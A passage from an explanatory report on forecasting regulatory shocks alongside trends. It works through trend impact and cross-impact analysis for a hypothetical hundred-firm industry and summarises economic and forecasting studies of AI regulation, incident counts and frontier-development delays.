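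Customers can also switch AI models faster. Shadow banks took eight years to gain 20 percentage points of the mortgage market. On OpenRouter, Chinese models went from at most a quarter of traffic in 2025 to the lead by early June 2026. Replacing a model is much easier than replacing a power plant, although most businesses move more slowly than OpenRouter's users.

The mortgage and chip card cases are therefore the closest to rules on AI models and software. In both, the rule covers only part of the market, and people can get the service from another supplier or through another channel. The chip card case is the better guide to misuse because thieves went wherever protection was weakest, and hackers who lose access to a closed model can similarly look for an open-weight one.

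Coal plants and reactors are poor comparisons for software but better ones for the hardware it runs on. Data centers, chip factories and the power plants that supply them take years to build, so a new rule can arrive during construction, as it did for reactors in 1979. The bracero case is a useful comparison for the chip controls because in both, a government cut off something producers relied on, and the result depended on whether a replacement already existed.

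Some effects of sudden changes should also be easier to reverse. Fable 5 was back on sale the day after the government lifted the controls, whereas a closed coal plant usually stays closed. But a company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it even if the original order is lifted, and Beijing kept restricting Nvidia's chips after Washington loosened its own rules.

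## Methods for forecasting a rule and a trend together

EPA's forecast of coal plant closures went wrong mainly because it paired the mercury rule with a single path for gas prices. For about half a century, forecasters have had ways to combine uncertain events with trends. Theodore Gordon, whose contribution to forecasting methods The Millennium Project (2024) praised, worked on the two main ones, trend impact analysis and cross-impact analysis. Neither normally includes the interaction effect, but an analyst can add it with a small table.

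### Trend impact analysis

A trend impact analysis starts with a baseline curve, which extends past data into the future as if nothing surprising will happen. According to Mills and Bishop (2000), in *Applied Futurism*, a study guide for actuaries, experts then list events that could push the trend off this curve. They estimate four things about each event:

1. the probability that it happens by each of several dates
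2. the delay before it has any effect
3. its maximum effect, and how long it takes to get there
4. its lasting effect, and how long it takes to settle

In the guide's example, an event has a 15% chance of happening by 2000, 25% by 2010 and 50% by 2020. The trend stays at the baseline for two years after the event, is 15% above it after five years, and is 5% below it from the tenth year on. A rule that exempts existing products could produce this pattern if sellers rushed to launch products before the deadline and launched fewer afterwards.

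The analyst multiplies each possible effect by its probability and adds the results to the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule has a 10% chance of passing in each of 2027, 2028 and 2029, or 30% in all. Once passed, it has no effect for a year, then cuts a product's sales by 10% after two years, 20% after three, 15% after four and 10% from then on.

| Year | Baseline sales | Expected effect of the rule | Adjusted forecast |
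|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 110 | −1% | 109 |
| 2030 | 120 | −3% | 116 |
| 2031 | 130 | −4.5% | 124 |
| 2032 | 140 | −4.5% | 134 |
| 2033 | 150 | −3.5% | 145 |
| 2034 | 160 | −3% | 155 |

In 2031, a rule passed in 2027, 2028 or 2029 would be four, three or two years old, so the expected effect is 10% × (−15 − 20 − 10) = −4.5%.

Sales in 2031 will be 10–20% below the baseline if the rule passes and on the baseline if it doesn't, so the average forecast of 4.5% below matches neither outcome. Analysts therefore often simulate the future many times with random draws and report the range of results along with the average.

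When a rule coincides with a trend, the main problem is that the experts fix the size of each effect in advance. In this example, the rule cuts sales by the same percentage whether or not the product's costs have collapsed in the meantime.

### Cross-impact analysis

Cross-impact analysis deals with events that make each other more or less likely. Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed it in 1966 and first used it in a game called Future, which Kaiser Aluminum gave away for its hundredth anniversary. Gordon (1994) explains in *Cross-Impact Method* that each card showed a possible event and its probability, and players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how it changed the chances of other events.

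In the full method, experts list events and estimate how likely each one is. For every pair, they then estimate how likely one event would be if the other happened. A computer program picks an event at random, uses a random number to determine whether it happens, and adjusts the probabilities of the remaining events. A run ends when every event has been determined, and the program often does thousands of runs. The share of runs in which an event happens is its new probability.

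The program adjusts odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. In one of Gordon's examples, an event's probability rises from 25% to 60% if another event occurs, so its odds are multiplied by 4.5, from 0.33 to 1.5. Multiplying the odds can never push a probability above 100%.

The estimates also have to be consistent. If one event has a 50% chance and another a 60% chance, they must happen together in at least 10 of every 100 possible futures. So if the 60% event happens, the chance of the 50% event must be between 17% (10/60) and 83% (50/60). An expert who gives a number outside this range has to change one of the estimates. Gordon thought that what experts learn from these corrections was one of the main benefits of the method.

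### A forecast for the hundred firms

The next forecast is of closures within five years in the same invented industry of 100 firms. The trend is now a large fall in costs that helps the firms' competitors. An analyst puts the chance of the rule at 30% and the chance of the cost fall at 80%. Cheap products spread quickly and worry lawmakers, so the analyst gives the rule a 35% chance if costs fall and a 10% chance if they don't. These estimates are consistent with the overall 30%, since 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.30.

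An analyst who models the rule and the cost fall separately starts from the 2 closures that would happen anyway and adds 3 for the rule and 8 for the cost fall, weighting each addition by its probability:

2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.8 × 8 = 9.3 closures.

To include the interaction effect, the analyst needs the probability of each of the four situations. The next table gives these probabilities twice, once assuming the rule and the fall in costs are unrelated and once assuming the rule is more likely if costs fall.

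| Situation | Firms that close | Chance if unrelated | Chance if a cost fall makes the rule likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 14% | 18% |
| Rule only | 5 | 6% | 2% |
| Cost fall only | 10 | 56% | 52% |
| Both | 40 | 24% | 28% |

If they are unrelated, the forecast is

0.14 × 2 + 0.06 × 5 + 0.56 × 10 + 0.24 × 40 = 15.8 closures.

If a cost fall makes the rule likelier, it is

0.18 × 2 + 0.02 × 5 + 0.52 × 10 + 0.28 × 40 = 16.9 closures.

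Leaving out the interaction effect lowers the forecast by 6.5 closures, while leaving out the link between the two probabilities lowers it by only 1.1. Even a stronger link could not matter much more. The rule has a 30% chance overall and costs have an 80% chance of falling, so the rule's chance if costs fall is at most 0.30 ÷ 0.80 = 37.5%, which would give a forecast of 17.4 closures.

The link between the rule and the cost matters only because their effects interact. If the effects simply added up, the forecast would be 9.3 however closely the two were linked. Mills and Bishop suggest combining trend impact analysis with cross-impact analysis when events depend on each other. That improves the probabilities, but an analyst who still adds up separate effects will get 9.3.

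An analyst with little time can get much closer to 16.9 by asking how many more firms the rule would close after costs have fallen, instead of how many it would close at today's costs. Both forecasts start from the 10 closures expected if costs fall. Using today's costs gives 10 + 0.3 × 3 = 10.9, and using the lower costs gives 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 19. The second forecast is too high, mainly because it treats the cost fall as certain.

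### Which estimates deserve the most work

Gordon recommends changing one estimate at a time and rerunning the analysis. If the result barely changes, the estimate isn't worth more effort. The table shows the results of this test for the hundred firms.

| Estimate | Changed to | Forecast closures |
|---|---|---|
| 40 firms close with both | 30 or 50 | 14.1 or 19.7 |
| 35% chance of the rule if costs fall | 25% or 45% | 14.5 or 19.3 |
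| 80% chance that costs fall | 70% or 90% | 15.0 or 18.7 |
| 10% chance of the rule if costs don't fall | 0% or 20% | 16.8 or 16.9 |
| 5 firms close with the rule only | 0 or 10 | 16.8 or 17.0 |

An impact assessment that assumes current costs would mostly estimate the last row, the rule's effect without the trend. That estimate hardly matters in this example, because a rule without a cost fall has only a 2% chance of happening. It would matter a lot if the trend were unlikely.

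Gordon also uses the method to test policies. Suppose lawmakers exempt small firms, so that 20 firms close instead of 40 when the rule and the fall in costs coincide. The forecast drops from 16.9 to 11.3. Adding up the separate effects would miss this benefit, because that calculation never includes the 40 closures.

### A rule whose effect reverses as computing gets cheaper

Economists have started to build models of AI that include both a policy and a trend. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, study a company that owns a large AI model and two competing firms, such as sellers of AI legal assistants, that pay to adapt it with their own data (fine-tuning). Using more data improves a firm's product, but the model's owner needs more computing power and the firm's staff spend more time preparing the data.

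The researchers compare three policies:

- making prices easier to compare, so that the firms compete harder on price
- making quality easier to compare, for instance by banning false claims about what a product can do
- subsidizing computing power

The results depend on the cost of computing plus twice the cost of preparing data. More price competition helps consumers only when this sum is above a threshold. When the sum is low, firms respond to lower prices by cutting quality, and consumers lose more from the lower quality than they gain from the lower prices. Subsidies are worth their cost only when the sum is below a threshold. More quality competition helps consumers at any cost level.

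As computing gets cheaper, a price rule that helped consumers can therefore start to harm them, and subsidies that were wasteful can become worthwhile. One passage of the paper's policy advice recommends the reverse, which contradicts the paper's propositions.

The cost of preparing data may keep subsidies from becoming worthwhile, even as computing gets cheaper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that subsidies become worthwhile when twice the cost of preparing data plus the cost of computing falls below 3. If preparing data costs 1 and computing costs 2, the sum is 4, and it drops below 3 once computing costs less than 1. If preparing data costs 1.6, the sum can't fall below 3.2 even if computing is free. In that case, a regulator who watched only the price of chips would wrongly expect subsidies to become worthwhile.

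In this economic model, cheaper computing always benefits consumers and the AI model's owner, but it can reduce the two firms' profits. When fine-tuning gets cheaper, each firm spends more on quality to keep up with the other, and the owner may charge more for running the AI model. Software sellers under the EU AI Act who have to pass their savings on to customers are in a similar position. The paper does not estimate costs or thresholds in a real market, so it can suggest which way a policy's effect will change but not when.

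Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, find a similar dependence on model performance. In their analysis, a regulator decides how open a model must be to count as open source, and developers whose models fall short pay a penalty. A model's performance determines whether a higher penalty or a stricter definition has more effect on how developers release it. Without regulation, developers of better models generally prefer to keep them closed, because customers will pay for access. A fixed penalty may therefore have less effect as models improve, though this depends on simplifying assumptions about how developers divide revenue.

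### Forecasts of AI incidents

Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, forecast how many AI incidents and hazards the world will have per month by 2030. They used an OECD database that recorded about 20 a month in 2018 and more than 500 by late 2023, with a peak of 844 in early 2024. Their three scenarios extend this record under different levels of oversight:

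| Scenario | Monthly incidents and hazards by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Unchecked adoption of AI | Possibly more than 2,500 |
| Oversight that slows the growth | About 1,000 |
| Strong oversight | Possibly fewer than now |

The researchers assumed that strong oversight would reduce incidents. The gap between the rows shows how much the forecast depends on that assumption, but it is not evidence for the assumption or an estimate of what oversight would achieve.

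A separate simulation in the same paper is more useful for forecasting. It compares four ways for a regulator to choose which reports of AI risks to investigate when it doesn't have time for them all: in order of arrival, at random, by priority, or by priority while covering many types of risk. The two priority methods dealt better with the most serious risks, especially those that experts reported. But they could neglect problems reported by ordinary users, who might then stop reporting. The choice of method can therefore change the incident count, so a forecaster who sees the count fall needs to check whether people have stopped reporting.

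### Six weeks of delay and two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modeled how much delays at AI companies would slow progress. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while its other research continued. Amodei also proposed that AI companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, and said Anthropic would try a 14-day wait. A legal waiting period would be a regulatory shock, unlike Anthropic's own delays, which no official ordered.

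*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median estimates, but the possible values vary widely.

| Measure | Modeled delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, about 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work is |
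| 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |

The six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only about 2–3 days. Researchers can keep finding better methods in the meantime, so most of the trend continues. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to every new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is longer than the wait, probably because slower research on one model also postpones the ones that build on it. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

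The two sets of estimates agree closely, but both come from the same model, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The figures for the 60–90-day wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Still, the comparison between measures is probably more reliable than any single number. If the model is right, a forecaster who treated six weeks of delay at a leading company as six weeks of delay to the trend would be wrong by a factor of roughly 14 to 21.

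### Guessed probabilities

The most obvious objection to these methods is that their probabilities are guesses. Mills and Bishop accept that the likelihood of an event and the timing and size of its effect are hard to estimate. Cross-impact analysis replaces some guesses with guesses about pairs of events, and Gordon admits that nobody has proved these are more accurate.

Such guesses can conflict, as they do in Gordon's own example. In it, chemical companies have a 20% chance of seeing declining returns on conventional research, and if they do, there is a 50% chance that much research moves to computers. That implies a 10% chance of both. But the move to computers has a 25% chance, and if it happens, the chance of declining returns is only 5%, which implies a 1.25% chance of both. Each estimate is within the permitted range, so the consistency check doesn't catch the conflict.

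The likely reason is that the numbers describe causes. Poor returns could push companies toward computers, and computers could then improve the returns. Someone estimating the hundred firms could make the same mistake by reasoning that the chance of a cost fall stays at 80% if the rule passes, because a rule doesn't make costs fall. The chance actually rises to 0.28 ÷ 0.30 = 93%, because a rule is a sign that costs have probably fallen. It is safer to estimate the link in one direction and calculate the other.

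Kim and Lee (2023), in *A Study on Trend Impact Analysis Based of Adaptive Neuro-Fuzzy Inference System*, propose improving the guesses with a machine learning system that estimates how likely an event is over time, at different degrees of severity. *An enhanced approach for Trend Impact Analysis* also lets events vary in severity, which suits rules, since a legislature can pass a strict version or a mild one. But a machine learning system needs past examples, and there was no earlier order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026.

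A forecaster who gives no probabilities is still guessing, only less openly. Writing the guesses down lets others test which ones matter and check them later. But good probabilities also depend on understanding how people will respond. The economists who wrote about farm wages in 1965 and 1966 correctly predicted no lasting gain. They gave no probabilities, but they considered what farmers would use instead of workers.

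### Too many combinations

With 10 events, experts have to estimate 90 effects of one event on another, and with 40 events, 1,560. Gordon warns that some experts may fall asleep before they finish. The estimates also cover only pairs, but three or more events can have a combined effect, as weak demand, wind power and cheap gas did on coal plants in the eastern United States. Ten events form 120 groups of three, so asking experts about every group would be impractical.

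Analysts can avoid most of this work by choosing fewer events. Mills and Bishop note in their advice on writing scenarios that two uncertain forces with two outcomes each give four scenarios, three give eight, and four give 16, which is too many for one study. One rule and two trends are probably enough for most forecasts. Analysts can also make rough estimates for unlikely combinations, such as a rule without a fall in cost, which has a 2% chance.

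An analyst who leaves out events may pick the wrong two trends and miss an interaction with a third. A quick check is to ask which other change could wipe out the firms' remaining profit.

### Events that nobody lists

Mills and Bishop say that any list of events is certainly incomplete, and this is the hardest objection to answer. For example, few people in May 2026 would have listed an order that took Fable 5 offline worldwide.

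It helps to list the powers officials already have instead of imagining specific events. An analyst who knew of the Commerce Department's letters to chip companies could have asked which other products such a letter might cover, and AI models would have been a plausible answer. This is easier to see in hindsight, and the analyst would still have had to guess how likely a letter about AI models was.

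Analysts can use past surprises to estimate roughly how many official actions their list will miss. If a third of the major official actions in an industry over the last ten years had been on nobody's list, an analyst can expect about one unlisted action for every two listed ones. This estimate doesn't show what effects the unlisted actions will have, so it is a reason to widen the range of the forecast but not to move its center.

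### A short procedure

An analyst could combine the methods in seven steps:

1. Choose an outcome that anyone can check and a date, such as the number of firms that close by the end of 2031.
2. Extend the trend to that date along a faster path and a slower one, and write down which laws each path assumes.
3. List the actions that officials could take under existing powers or pending bills. Estimate the chance of each one on each path, and calculate the overall chance from those estimates.
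4. Estimate the outcome in all four situations, starting with the rule and the trend together. Ask what buyers would switch to in each.
5. Multiply each outcome by its chance and add the results. Report the four outcomes as well as the average.
6. Change each estimate by a plausible amount, and spend the remaining time on the ones that move the forecast most.
7. Choose thresholds to watch, and write down in advance how the forecast will change when the industry crosses them.

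A useful threshold is a point where a firm, a customer or an official would make a different decision. For AI rules, these four seem the most useful:

| Threshold | What changes |
|---|---|
| A firm's yearly earnings fall to the fixed cost of complying | The rule can now close the firm |
| Inference plus human oversight costs less than a use is worth | With enough customers, the product can pay for its compliance, as in the break-even calculation for the EU AI Act |
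| An open-weight model passes the test that led officials to restrict a closed one | A new order can no longer remove the capability, and users have somewhere to go |
| Officials apply an existing power to a new kind of product | Similar actions against other companies become more likely |

For the hundred firms, the analyst can calculate in advance how each development would change the forecast. If costs fall and lawmakers haven't yet decided on the rule, the forecast rises from 16.9 closures to 0.35 × 40 + 0.65 × 10 = 20.5. If costs clearly stay high, it drops to 0.10 × 5 + 0.90 × 2 = 2.3. If the rule passes before anyone knows what costs will do, it rises to about 38.
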